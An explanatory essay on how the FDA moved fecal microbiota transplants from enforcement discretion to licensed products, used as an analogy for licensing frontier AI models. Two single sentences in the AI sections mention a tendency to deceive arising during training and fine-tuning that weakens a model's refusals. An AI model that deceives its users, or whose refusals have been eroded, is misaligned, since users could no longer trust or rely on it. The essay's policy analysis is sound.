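# From Experimental Drug to Licensed Product: Fecal Transplants in the United States and a Staged Route for AI Models

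## Fecal transplants, experimental drugs and the question for AI

In fecal microbiota transplantation (FMT), a doctor puts processed stool from a healthy donor into a patient's gut to restore its bacteria. It is mainly used to treat *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a bacterial gut infection that often follows antibiotics, tends to recur and can kill. Since 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, has treated donated stool as an experimental drug, but it let doctors use stool for this one infection outside the usual rules for such drugs. In November 2022 the FDA narrowed that exemption and licensed the first product made from stool. It licensed a second in 2023. This history is relevant to AI because the regulator had to catch up with a treatment that was already in use and had fairly clear benefits but unclear risks.

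### The infection and the treatment

*C. difficile* causes almost half a million infections a year in the United States, according to *About C. diff*, a web page from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Its spores can survive on surfaces for months or years. Most healthy people who swallow them never fall ill, because other gut bacteria help suppress *C. difficile*. Antibiotics kill many of those bacteria, and the damage can last for months. People are up to ten times more likely to get the infection while taking an antibiotic or in the month after finishing one. The usual treatment is another antibiotic, either vancomycin or fidaxomicin, taken for at least ten days.

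That treatment can lead to another episode. According to the leading theory, described in *The Future of Stool Banks* (Hoffmann, Langel and colleagues, 2022), the drug keeps the normal gut bacteria depleted but mostly spares the *C. difficile* spores. When the patient stops taking it, the spores germinate and multiply with little competition. Their toxins then damage the lining of the intestine, which makes another episode more likely. Hoffmann and colleagues report that 10 to 30% of patients have at least one recurrence, and that the risk rises after each episode. *Clostridioides difficile*, a fact sheet for health professionals, gives a rate near the bottom of that range, about one in nine within two to eight weeks. It also reports that one in eight people aged 65 or older with a healthcare-associated infection dies within a month of diagnosis.

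FMT treats the infection by restoring competing bacteria. Someone mixes donor stool with a liquid such as saline, and a doctor delivers the mixture by colonoscope, by enema or through a tube in the nose. Some patients swallow it in capsules instead. Hoffmann and colleagues trace the idea to a fourth-century Chinese remedy called "yellow soup", and the first published report of a fecal enema in Western medicine dates from 1958. Vancomycin then largely replaced the procedure, until antibiotics began to fail in a growing number of patients.

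### The Dutch trial

By the early 2010s doctors had reported success in more than 300 patients, but nobody had run a randomised trial. *Duodenal Infusion of Donor Feces for Recurrent Clostridium difficile* (van Nood, Vrieze and colleagues, 2013) reported the first, an Amsterdam trial that compared FMT with vancomycin. Between January 2008 and April 2010 the trial enrolled 43 patients who had relapsed after at least one adequate course of antibiotics. Thirty-five of them had relapsed more than once.

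Seventeen patients were randomly assigned to receive donor stool. They took vancomycin for four or five days, had a bowel lavage (four litres of solution to flush out the gut) and the next day received the stool through a tube running from the nose to the small intestine. Thirteen other patients took vancomycin for 14 days. Another thirteen took the same course and also had the lavage, so that the researchers could tell whether any benefit came from flushing the gut rather than from the stool. The team screened 77 potential donors by questionnaire and by blood and stool tests, and accepted 25. Patients received each donation within six hours.

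Patients counted as cured if they did not relapse within ten weeks, and a committee that did not know which treatment each patient had received decided who met that standard. The researchers excluded one patient in the donor-stool group from the analysis because a failing kidney graft had forced a change of treatment before the study treatment began.

| Treatment | Patients analysed | Cures |
|---|---|---|
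| Donor stool, first infusion only | 16 | 13 (81%) |
| Donor stool, counting second infusions | 16 | 15 (94%) |
| Vancomycin | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| Vancomycin and bowel lavage | 13 | 3 (23%) |

The plan called for 40 patients in each group. So many patients in the two vancomycin groups relapsed that the trial's monitoring board analysed the results early and advised the researchers to stop. The threshold for stopping was a difference so large that chance would produce it less than once in a thousand trials if the treatments were equally effective. Eighteen of the patients who had relapsed on vancomycin then received donor stool outside the trial protocol, and 15 of them recovered.

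Stopping the trial early made its estimate of the benefit less precise. Cure was about three times as common with donor stool as with vancomycin alone, but the 99.9% confidence interval on that ratio runs from 1.08 to 290. FMT beat vancomycin in these patients, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The conditions of the comparison also favored FMT. The researchers had expected vancomycin to cure 60% of patients, and it did far worse, probably because it had already failed in most of them. Both patients and doctors also knew which treatment each patient was getting.

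Later trials mostly support the result, though the gap was smaller in the best-blinded one. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a 2016 double-blind trial by Kelly and others in which the control patients received their own stool back. The cure rate was 91% with donor stool and 63% with the patients' own, which shows how many people can recover without a donor. A 2019 trial by Hvas and others, summarised in the review *Microbiota-Based Therapies for Recurrent Clostridium difficile Infection*, compared FMT with both standard antibiotics. Symptoms resolved in 92% of patients after FMT, 42% after fidaxomicin and 19% after vancomycin.

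Safety is harder to judge from a trial this small. Nearly every patient in Amsterdam had diarrhea on the day of the infusion, and it passed within three hours. The researchers traced no infection to the donor stool. But zero cases among 16 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 17%, and the trial had excluded people with badly weakened immune systems, for whom stray bacteria are most dangerous. In *Ten-Year Follow-Up of Patients Treated with Fecal Microbiota Transplantation*, Ooijevaar, van Nood and colleagues (2021) followed up all 34 patients who had eventually received donor stool. They found no new autoimmune, gastrointestinal or malignant disease and no death that they could attribute directly to FMT. By then 24 of the 34 had died, mostly of causes expected in frail patients with a median age of 73, and the median follow-up was three and a half years. Ooijevaar and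 colleagues seem right to draw no firm conclusion about younger patients.

### What the law forbids and what it exempts

Under the U.S. Code (2020), nobody may introduce a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application. The U.S. Code's *Regulation of biological products* (2021) likewise bars vaccines, blood, serums and similar medicines from interstate commerce without a biologics licence, and a violation can bring up to a year in prison. Stool that a doctor gives to treat *C. difficile* infection counts as both a drug and a biological product, according to the FDA's *Enforcement Policy Regarding Investigational New Drug Requirements for Use of Fecal Microbiota* (2022).

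On its own, the ban would make new medicines nearly impossible to test, because a company needs evidence from patients to win a licence but could not ship the product to the doctors who would gather it. Congress therefore instructed the government to set terms for exempting biological products under investigation. A sponsor (the person or company responsible for a study) claims the exemption by filing an investigational new drug application, or IND. The FDA's explanatory page, *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, describes the IND as an exemption from the approval requirement, so it is not a provisional approval. The sponsor submits animal data, manufacturing details and a study plan, then waits 30 days while FDA staff check whether the study would expose people to unreasonable risk, which does not require them to conclude that the drug works.

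Enforcement discretion is a looser arrangement in which an agency announces that it will not enforce a rule that still applies, usually on conditions. The FDA did this for FMT in July 2013, when it said that doctors treating *C. difficile* infection that had not responded to standard therapies could do so without an IND, provided, among other things, that the patient consented. A doctor relying on such a policy has no statutory exemption like the one that comes with an IND. FDA guidance documents create no rights and do not bind the agency, so it can withdraw the policy without a change in the law.

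A biologics licence permits a company to market a product for a stated use. To get one, the company must show that the product is "safe, pure, and potent" and that the facility meets standards designed to keep it so. The permission is narrow. When the FDA (2022) licensed Rebyota, a liquid preparation of donor stool, it specified the patients (adults who had just taken antibiotics for a recurrent infection), the purpose (preventing another recurrence), the building in Roseville, Minnesota, where it could be made, and the size of the dose. Ferring Pharmaceuticals, the licence holder, needs written approval before it changes the manufacturing or the label.

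A treatment can be outside the drug rules, conditionally exempt from them, or licensed. FMT has been in all three positions, at least as its users understood them. Before 2013, many researchers assumed that the drug rules did not apply to it. The study *Low Level Engraftment and Improvement following a Single Colonoscopic Administration*, which tested FMT in people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease, began in 2012 on that assumption. Its investigators stopped early when the FDA began to require an IND, then applied for one under a new protocol. After July 2013, most FMT for *C. difficile* was conditionally exempt, some of it under INDs and much of it because the FDA chose not to enforce the IND requirement. Rebyota was the first licensed product, but its licensing did not end the conditional exemption. A hospital can still prepare stool from a donor screened at the direction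 of the patient's own doctor, even though a licensed product is available for the same disease.

### The route in dates

*Regulatory Considerations for Microbiome Based Therapeutics* (Carlson, 2022), a talk by an FDA scientist, covers the steps up to 2016. The later dates come from the agency's guidance and licence letters.

- **May 2013.** At a public workshop the FDA announces that it classifies FMT as a drug and a biologic, an event that Khoruts (2025), in *The challenges and opportunities in the expanding horizons of microbiota transplant therapies*, credits with setting off a race among companies to bring out the first product. Doctors who use FMT now need an IND.
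- **July 2013.** The FDA retreats for one condition. It adopts enforcement discretion for *C. difficile* infection that has not responded to standard therapies, with immediate effect.
- **March 2014 and March 2016.** The FDA publishes two drafts of a narrower policy. The 2014 draft would cover only donors known to the patient or the doctor. The 2016 draft would instead leave out stool banks, establishments that collect, prepare and store donor stool for distribution to others.
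- **November 2022.** The FDA makes the 2016 approach final. Stool banks lose the benefit of enforcement discretion and must work under INDs.
- **30 November 2022.** The FDA licenses Rebyota.
- **26 April 2023.** The FDA (2023) licenses Vowst, capsules of bacterial spores from donor stool made by Seres Therapeutics, for the same use in adults.

The first licence came almost ten years after the workshop. For most of that time, the great majority of FMT patients received it outside any trial. Hoffmann and colleagues date its acceptance as a standard of care to 2017, five years before any stool product was licensed.

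### Why compare an AI model with a drug

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. People compare its release to that of a drug because the maker can't work out from the design alone what either product will do. Chemists need trials to learn whom a molecule harms even when they know its exact structure, and developers who have every number inside a model still need to run it to find out what it can do. Tests before release catch only some of this. Users can't easily check for themselves, and the maker usually gains by releasing early. Drug law deals with these problems through approval regulation, which requires testing and lets a regulator refuse the next step. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a drug is licensed for a particular condition and group of patients, called its indication, while people use one frontier model for thousands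 of unrelated tasks. A drug also mostly harms the person who takes it, whereas a model can help its user harm somebody else.

FMT is a closer match for AI models than most drugs are. An ordinary new drug is covered by the ban from its first day, and hardly anyone outside a trial can get it. Clinics were already using stool when the FDA stepped in, and it was not hard to get. It was also hard to regulate. The review *Fecal microbiota transplantation for pediatric Clostridioides difficile infection* notes that its composition can vary from dose to dose even with the same donor, and that nobody fully understands how it works. Much of this could also describe frontier models, which the public was using before any regulator had decided how to classify them.

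For AI to follow the same order of exemption, trial and licence, there would first have to be a rule to be exempt from, and in the United States a general licence requirement for frontier models is still only a proposal. Given such a rule, a government could grant trial exemptions, which are permissions to test an AI system on real people or tasks before the ordinary rules apply in full. The trials would then have to produce enough evidence for a regulator to grant or refuse a licence. The Amsterdam researchers got a clear answer on benefit from 43 patients because a cure is easy to define and shows within ten weeks. With frontier models, a regulator would mostly be asking about harm, which may be rare, slow to appear or caused deliberately. There was also less evidence about the harms of FMT than about its benefits.

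## Deciding what is regulated: donated stool and an AI model

Before a regulator can exempt, test or license something, it has to decide what that thing is. A few doctors asked the FDA as early as 2010 whether they needed an IND for stool transplants. The agency told them they did, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, but it made no public announcement until 2013. Science News' *To regulate fecal transplants, FDA has to first answer a serious question* lists the options as a drug, a bodily tissue, a little of both, or a procedure. The choice mattered a great deal because a company must run clinical trials before it can sell a drug, but a bank that supplies bone or skin for grafts usually doesn't have to, and a doctor needs no federal licence to perform a procedure.

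### Why the FDA called stool a drug and a biological product

The first footnote of the FDA's 2022 guidance classifies stool for transplant as both a drug and a biological product. The footnote doesn't explain why, but the reasoning is fairly easy to reconstruct from the legal definitions. Drugs include products intended to diagnose, cure, treat or prevent disease, so stool becomes a drug once a doctor means to cure an infection with it. The definition of a biological product lists materials such as viruses, serums and toxins, plus anything "analogous" to them, and a suspension of live bacteria fits that well enough.

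The biological label also brought a style of regulation that focuses on how a product is made. Congress passed the first biologics law in 1902, after contaminated antiserum had killed more than twenty children. That law required licences for the establishments that made these products. Congress added a licence for each product in 1944, and manufacturers needed both until 1997. The early products were crude, and nobody could fully analyse them. Makers of ordinary drugs can change their process and then test the finished drug to show that it is still the same, but makers of biologics often can't, so they have to keep the process steady.

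### Tissue, medical practice and cord blood

Rebiotix, which developed Rebyota, asked the FDA in 2012 whether it could treat stool as human tissue. The agency's Tissue Reference Group replied that bacteria isolated from a donor's feces did not qualify, but published no reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest two reasons: the bacteria are not human cells, and the tissue rules exclude most substances the body secretes, such as milk.

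Tissue status would have required stool banks to register, screen donors, handle material cleanly, report harms and admit inspectors. It would not have required trials or a licence, provided that the stool met four conditions:

- Processing must not alter the material's relevant biological characteristics.
- The material must do the same basic job in the recipient as in the donor.
- Nobody may combine it with anything except water, simple salt solutions, or sterilising, preserving or storage agents that raise no new safety concern.
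- If it affects the whole body or depends on living cells to work, it must come from the patient or a close blood relative. Reproductive tissue is exempt from this condition.

Hoffmann and colleagues think stool meets the first three criteria. It fails the fourth when the donor is a stranger, as most are. But the FDA designed the exception for relatives mainly around cord blood, where a close genetic match reduces the risk of an immune reaction. Stool from a stranger is unlikely to cause such a reaction. Relatives may be worse donors, because they can share the patient's risk factors and may be less honest about drug use or sex.

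Two gastroenterologists, Colleen Kelly and Alexander Khoruts, argued on biological grounds that stool should be regulated as tissue, because gut bacteria evolved with their human hosts and a transplant of them repairs damaged tissue. The practical argument seems stronger. Much of the danger in stool comes from the donor, and the tissue rules contain detailed requirements for screening donors, whereas the ordinary biologics rules leave screening to each trial's protocol. In a post for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, the law professor Rachel Sachs argued that treating stool as a drug regulates it both too much and too little.

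By early 2020 the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy and Australia regulated stool for transplant as tissue. European Union officials had concluded that EU tissue law did not cover it, because the human cells in feces are not what treats the recipient, but they left member states free to apply tissue standards. The main drawback of this approach is that nobody has to prove the treatment works. That matters little for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, since trials have shown a benefit, but it matters more for other diseases. The FDA has said, however, that tissue promoted for unproven treatments would lose its exemption from licensing.

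Doctors who performed transplants before 2013 probably believed they were simply practising medicine, since they were treating patients with donors' stool and no company sold anything. They had a precedent in American tissue banks, which had operated on the same understanding since the 1940s. Strict rules were also hard to enforce. The FMT Foundation estimated that people performed about 10,000 transplants a year at home in the early years of OpenBiome, a nonprofit stool bank founded in 2012.

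This argument works for one doctor and one patient, but OpenBiome shipped more than 60,000 treatments to doctors nationwide. The precedent isn't much help either. The FDA issued emergency rules for tissue banks in December 1993, after reports of infected tissue imports and of a donor who had tested negative for HIV but passed it on.

Some experts want a hybrid model similar to the rules for human tissue, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Future of Feces* (2022). One possible template is cord blood, which doctors collect from the umbilical cord for its stem cells. In 1996 the FDA proposed to require INDs and extensive trials for it, but parents and companies protested, and the agency split the category. Cord blood for the child or a close relative now counts only as tissue. Cord blood for a stranger is also a biologic, and the bank that supplies it needs a licence or an IND.

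When the FDA granted the first cord blood licence in 2011, it relied partly on safety and effectiveness data in a public docket, so the bank did not have to produce all the evidence itself. Stool banks could have used years of published results in the same way. However, only eight public cord blood banks had a licence by February 2019, so the hybrid would probably still have been difficult for a nonprofit stool bank, though easier than the full drug route.

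### Stool that varies by donor and day

In an IND for a biologic, the sponsor must name the strains in the product, give their source, and set acceptable limits for identity, strength, quality and purity. Stool has no fixed composition, because it changes with the donor and the day. The bacteria also interact with each other and with the patient, so a single donation may act differently in two people. Researchers don't know which bacteria produce the cure, so it is hard to say which differences matter. Mark Smith, who founded OpenBiome, doubted that its manufacturing process could meet the requirements for a licence.

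The FDA got around this in the exemption by defining what people may do to stool rather than what stool must contain. The 2022 policy covers only "minimally processed" material. A laboratory may sieve it, spin it in a centrifuge, change the liquid, add a protectant for freezing, freeze-dry it and package it. A laboratory goes beyond minimal processing if it increases or reduces particular species, selects groups of bacteria, or deliberately changes the microbial mix in some other way. So a capsule of freeze-dried whole stool can qualify, but a liquid cannot if someone has removed a species from it.

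An inspector can apply this rule by checking what the laboratory did, without knowing exactly what the stool contains. But the rule is a crude guide to risk, because two unaltered donations may differ from each other more than a small deliberate change would alter either one.

### What counts as one AI model

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out the conditions that make approval regulation workable for drugs. The first is an identifiable regulated unit, which for medicines is the molecule, even more than the company. The law helps create this unit through categories such as "investigational new drug", so an AI regulator wouldn't have to find an existing natural boundary.

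If the regulated unit is clearly defined, a company knows when it needs a new approval. The regulator can also pool reports from thousands of patients, which makes sense only if the patients all took much the same thing.

Frontier models make both harder. Developers and their customers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on a smaller set of examples. This changes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. They can also leave the weights alone and build scaffolding, software that gives the model instructions and tools and lets it work through a task in steps. Either can change what the system can do. If a thousand companies each modify a model, an incident at one may reveal little about the others' versions. A developer may also train a separate model with almost the same design and data as the last one, and it is unclear whether that should count as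 new.

A regulator could copy the FDA's line for stool and treat any deliberate change to the weights as more than minimal processing. This rule would be simple, but it would exempt every new tool given to the model, and a tool can add more risk than a fine-tune. Carpenter and Ezell also point out that danger can begin before release. A failed drug mostly goes unused, but someone could steal an unreleased model's weights and run them. A licence that applied only at the point of sale would come too late to prevent this.

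### Weights, systems and uses

**Model weights** are the easiest unit to identify, because a regulator can check whether two files are identical. But every further training step produces a different file, so the rule must define which changes matter. Computing power is the usual proxy, but a poor one, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) explain in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI introduced o1, which performs better when it has more computing time to work on an answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though its training almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

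**The deployed system** is the model together with its instructions, tools, safeguards and available computing power. Approval at this level would be the most informative because this is what people encounter. But companies adjust these systems all the time, so they would need an enormous number of approvals. Carpenter and Ezell add that the businesses deploying a model often lack the expertise, money and access to the developer's private information that rigorous testing requires.

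**The use** is the closest equivalent to a drug's indication. A regulator can define success and failure for software that assesses loan applications, but not for a model that does everything. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that some of the worst risks, such as a tendency to deceive, would arise during training, and users would have little chance of detecting them. They also think rules on use apply too widely. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments from businesses whose AI materially affected people's access to jobs or services. On their reading, a small firm might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Licensing by use would also miss people who want a model's help with an attack, since they wouldn't apply for a licence.

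### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, would regulate the developer instead. Their sample rule would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and expect that group to change more slowly than the models do.

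They also argue that many risks are not properties of any one model. A spy may steal a valuable algorithm, or an employee may sabotage the security systems. A capable model with no dangerous biological knowledge may become dangerous when the same company connects it to a weaker model that has some. A rule about the company can cover all of these risks and avoid the question of what counts as a new model. The developer would report at regular intervals on major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it was training, storing or running. Between reports, it would have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or create a substantial risk of severe harm.

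They contrast frontier AI mainly with drugs, and think it is more like banking. A company's conduct after it ships a pill can't usually make that pill more dangerous, but a failure inside a bank can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. Stool is like banking in one respect, because the safety of the next dose depends on whom the stool bank has accepted as a donor and what it has tested for. The FDA's 2022 policy reflects this by treating hospital laboratories and stool banks differently even if they process stool in the same way.

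Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to a spending threshold. The first is that a developer might split itself into smaller companies to stay under it. They answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. The second, which they find harder, is that a rule for the largest developers will miss dangerous capabilities if these spread to cheaper models. They reply that the frontier would still need special oversight, but admit that they have no very good answer for the models behind it.

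Licensing, which Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose, raises a further problem because the regulator needs something specific that it can refuse. If it licenses only the company, the company can release next year's model under last year's permission. If it reviews each "substantial" gain in capability, someone has to decide what is substantial, which brings back much of the argument about what counts as a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan could fairly reply that this argument is at least about capability and harm rather than the boundaries of a file. A wrong decision could leave an unapproved product with millions of users under a licensing rule, whereas under a disclosure rule it would mean a missing report.

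It seems better to make the developer responsible for continuing duties but have the regulator approve more than the developer alone. Drug licences already cover several things. Rebyota's, for example, specifies the product, its use, the company and the manufacturing building.

### Approving updates in advance

The FDA already deals with products that change after approval, because it regulates medical devices that contain AI, such as software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new review before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, so software that is regularly retrained could need repeated reviews. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new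 application.

In guidance for AI devices finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan in three parts. First, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. Second, it sets out how it will make and check each one, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the results the new version must achieve. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how its checks will control the risks. If an update fails the tests in the plan, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

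The FDA expects the changes to be specific, and the device must normally keep its intended use. The maker of the stroke software might get advance permission to retrain it on more scans or make it work with another brand of scanner, but the same plan couldn't cover diagnosing cancer.

This improves on the line for stool because the manufacturer has to test the result of a change as well as classify the change. The approach would be harder to apply to a frontier model. The maker of the stroke software can check a new version against scans for which doctors already know the answer, while tests for dangerous behavior are much less settled. A general-purpose model also has no narrow intended use to limit what the plan covers, so the regulator would have to set that limit another way, perhaps by listing the kinds of tools the model may control.

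### A new tool and a fine-tune

Suppose a regulator has licensed a general-purpose model, and a software company uses it to build an assistant that answers chemists' questions. The company later connects the assistant to a tool that orders chemicals and fine-tunes the model on several thousand laboratory protocols. Nobody has approved a change plan. Whether the company needs a new approval depends on what counts as the regulated unit.

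| Unit of approval | New approval for the ordering tool? | New approval for the fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, the weights are the same | Yes, unless the rule exempts small changes |
| Deployed system | Yes | Yes |
| Use | Yes, if the approved use is only answering questions | No, if the assistant still does the same job |
| Developer | No | No |

A rule based on weights gets the priorities wrong here, because it covers the fine-tuning on protocols but not the ordering tool. The tool lets the assistant obtain materials, while the protocols may teach the model little it didn't already know. But the regulator couldn't safely ignore all fine-tuning, because it can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests. Approval of the whole system would cover both changes, along with every minor edit to the assistant's instructions unless the rule exempted them. Under approval by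 use, whether the changes were covered would depend heavily on how broadly the regulator had worded the licence. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample rule, the software company would almost certainly spend too little to be covered, and the original developer might never learn of either change.

A change plan would make approval of the system more practical. It could allow fine-tuning on laboratory text without a new approval, as long as the company repeated a fixed set of tests of whether the model helps with dangerous chemistry and kept the old version whenever the new one did worse. The ordering tool would still need a new approval because the plan doesn't mention it.

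The software company would still need information about the original model that the developer may not want to share. Under drug law, a manufacturer can file confidential details with the FDA in a master file and authorise a sponsor to rely on them without seeing them. OpenBiome had such a file, and researchers who used its stool in their own trials could refer to it. An AI developer could do the same for the companies that build on its model.

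## Writing the exemption: the FDA's terms for fecal transplants from 2013

After the FDA classified donated stool as a drug, it had to decide how much of drug law to enforce against doctors already using it. The agency called its July 2013 policy temporary, but the policy stayed in force for more than nine years while the FDA published two drafts of a narrower one.

### The demand for INDs and the retreat

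At a public workshop on 2 and 3 May 2013, the FDA said that doctors would need an IND to treat *C. difficile* infection with donor stool. Regulators worried that, without oversight, patients might receive an unproven mixture of microbes that did more harm than good, according to *FDA Scrapping IND Approach for Fecal Transplants, Developing Guidance on New Approach* (Gaffney, 2013).

Doctors objected mainly to the cost and the paperwork. Colleen Kelly, one of the two gastroenterologists who wanted stool regulated as tissue, told the workshop she had spent "hundreds of hours" on the IND for a single study (Lietzan 2019, *Access Before Evidence and the Price of the FDA's New Drug Authorities*). A drug company has staff for this, but a doctor with a handful of patients usually doesn't. Some critics warned that the rule would lead desperate patients to perform the procedure at home with whatever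 stool they could get.

In June the FDA relented and announced enforcement discretion for this infection. It formally issued the policy on 18 July, effective immediately and without prior public comment. In its notice, the FDA explained that it had acted quickly because patients with life-threatening infections urgently needed treatment. It also acknowledged that controlled trials had not yet fully evaluated the treatment's safety or efficacy.

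Under the FDA's terms, a physician could use FMT without an IND if the infection had not responded to standard therapies and the patient, or a legal representative, gave informed consent. The physician had to explain that the treatment was investigational and discuss its potential risks. Anyone using stool to treat another disease still needed an IND. Gaffney (2013) reported in *Regulatory Approach for Fecal Transplant Product Finalized in Abrupt Guidance Document* that the FDA "strongly encouraged" doctors to comply with the IND rules anyway. Few had much reason to, since they had just complained about the work this involved.

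The notice set no conditions on where the stool came from, who tested the donor or how many patients one donor could supply. It also didn't specify how many courses of antibiotics had to fail before an infection counted as unresponsive, and neither does the 2022 text.

### How OpenBiome grew under the exemption

These omissions allowed a national supplier to operate. The 2013 policy didn't mention stool banks, so doctors could use their material on the same terms as stool from a patient's relative. OpenBiome describes itself as the first public stool bank in the United States and the country's largest provider of material for FMT. Doctors who ordered its frozen stool no longer had to find and test a new donor for each patient. Some university hospitals ran their own banks.

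OpenBiome supplied more than 60,000 treatments in its first decade, or roughly 6,000 a year. Lietzan puts the number of Americans with relapsing infections at nearly 15,000 a year. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, since some patients needed a second treatment and some of the stool went to trials, but one nonprofit was clearly supplying a large share of the patients who might have qualified.

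A 2022 study of 5,344 people treated with the bank's stool found a cure rate of 78%, which OpenBiome considers consistent with the randomised trials. But the study covers fewer than one patient for every ten treatments shipped, and it can't show how many patients would have recovered without the treatment.

In the double-blind trial by Kelly and others, the cure rate was 28 percentage points higher with donor stool than with the patients' own stool. If OpenBiome's treatments reached 30,000 separate patients and the same gap applied to them, roughly 8,400 more people recovered than would have without donor stool. The benefit of the exemption could be much smaller, because some of these patients would have found a donor or joined a trial without it, but it probably still helped thousands of people.

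### Two drafts and a final text

All the comments the FDA received on the 2013 policy supported continued use of FMT without an IND, but the agency decided to narrow the policy. Its first draft, announced in the Federal Register (2014), would have required that the patient or the treating provider know the donor. The provider would also have had to direct the screening and testing of the donor and the stool. These conditions would have excluded most stool from OpenBiome, whose donors were strangers to the patient and usually to the doctor.

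Medical societies objected that the proposal could reduce both access and safety, according to *Regulatory Oversight of Fecal Microbiota Transplantation (FMT)* (Edelstein, 2021), OpenBiome's guide for doctors. The word "known" also caused trouble because the draft didn't specify whether a doctor had to have known the donor for years or could have met them just once.

In March 2016 the FDA replaced this draft with another that dropped the requirement for a "known" donor and explicitly excluded stool banks. The FDA said it wanted to limit the risk that comes from exposing many patients to one donor or manufacturing practice. It accepted that donations arranged for a particular patient also carry risks, but each exposes few people.

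This reasoning supports limiting the size of the worst accident, which is different from limiting the average harm. Suppose that one donor in 100 carries an infection that the tests miss. If 100 doctors each use a different donor for one patient, on average one patient is exposed. If a stool bank uses a single donor for all 100 patients, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are exposed. A bank that screens donors better than individual doctors do would expose fewer patients on average, even though each failure would affect more of them. The case for stricter rules on banks is therefore strong, but it doesn't follow that patients are safer without banks.

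Under the 2016 draft, stool banks could keep operating but would have to work under INDs, and the FDA offered to waive some of the usual requirements. It asked in particular whether an ethics committee needed to review the treatment of patients who received stool from a bank. RAPS's *Fecal Transplants to Treat C. difficile*, a report from a society of regulatory professionals, quoted one reaction welcoming more oversight of stool banking as long as it did not unduly burden doctors or limit patients' access.

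The final policy of November 2022 applies only to stool that does not come from a bank, and the FDA attaches three conditions:

- The provider obtains consent, after telling the patient that the treatment is investigational and discussing its reasonably foreseeable risks.
- The provider directs the screening and testing of the donor and the stool, for the purpose of treating that patient.
- The use raises no reported safety concerns and no potentially significant ones, such as poor storage or inadequate testing.

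The last condition was not in the FDA's notices of the earlier versions. It lets the agency act against one careless laboratory without rewriting the policy for everyone else. However, the text lists no required tests, so it makes the provider responsible for screening without defining how much is enough.

| | July 2013 | March 2014 draft | March 2016 draft | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
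| Status | In force until November 2022 | Never in force | Never in force | Replaced the 2013 policy |
| Who may use it | Treating physician | Licensed health care provider | Licensed health care provider | Licensed health care provider |
| For what | *C. difficile* infection not responding to standard therapies | Same | Same | Same |
| Consent | Must cover investigational status and potential risks | Adequate informed consent | Must cover investigational status and reasonably foreseeable risks | Same as 2016 draft |
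| Source of stool | No limit | Donor known to patient or provider | Not a stool bank | Not a stool bank |
| Who screens | No condition | Treating provider directs it | Treating provider directs it | Treating provider directs it |
| Who reports harm | No condition | No condition | No condition | Providers encouraged to report |
| Duration | "Interim" | "Interim" | "Interim" | "At this time" |

The disease stayed the same throughout. The FDA spent nine years deciding who could supply the stool.

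### Did easy access slow the trials?

The exemption let patients get FMT without joining a trial, and critics charged that this made the trials harder to fill. Someone who enrolled in a placebo-controlled trial of Rebyota might receive the placebo, but the same person could ask a gastroenterologist for stool from OpenBiome and be sure of getting the real treatment.

Rebiotix did have trouble recruiting patients. It had planned two phase 3 trials, the large final tests that normally come before a licence application. In slides for a 2022 meeting on the product, the FDA says that "recruitment difficulties" led it and Rebiotix to redesign one trial so that the analysis could also use data from an earlier study. According to a summary by the American College of Gastroenterology, the redesign replaced the second phase 3 trial. Rebiotix announced its first phase 3 patient in August 2017, more than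 five years before it received the licence.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to the exemption. The College's summary says only that patients "may be less likely" to join a placebo-controlled trial when they can get FMT elsewhere. Citeline's *FDA's Fecal Transplant Enforcement Discretion May Jeopardize Rebiotix's Approval Prospects* states more firmly that the exemption hurt enrollment, and that it might leave the company without strong enough data for approval. Neither source reports how many patients declined the trial for this reason. Placebo-controlled trials with narrow entry rules can fill slowly anyway, so the exemption was probably one of several causes. The American Gastroenterological Association reported that the FDA asked for new trial designs that might help with recruitment.

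The exemption also produced some evidence that the trials could not. Between 2015 and 2019, doctors at five sites treated patients with Rebiotix's own product under the policy. *Microbiota-Based Biotherapeutic Rbx2660 Improves Clostridioides Difficile Infection Outcomes in a Real-World Population* looked back at these patients and excluded nobody, whereas trials often leave out people with other serious illnesses. The study can't replace a trial, because the doctors chose whom to treat, but its patients were more like those a licensed product would reach.

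Ossorio and Zhou (2019), in *FMT and Microbial Medical Products*, took a much harsher view of the evidence. According to a note in *The Impact of Regulatory Policies on the Future of Fecal Microbiota Transplantation* (2019), they assert that little, if any, high-quality evidence supports FMT for any disease. That seems too strong for recurrent *C. difficile* infection, given the Amsterdam trial and later ones. But they had reason to worry about how the evidence would improve, since the FDA let doctors perform tens of thousands of treatments without requiring anyone to learn from them.

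### The incentive to seek a licence

Lietzan, a law professor at the University of Missouri, argues, more fundamentally, that the exemption put access and evidence in the wrong order. A company may have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to show that a drug is safe and effective. In return, the law temporarily protects the drug from copies. For twelve years, no rival can win approval for a biological product by relying on the first company's data. The company can recover its costs by charging high prices during that period.

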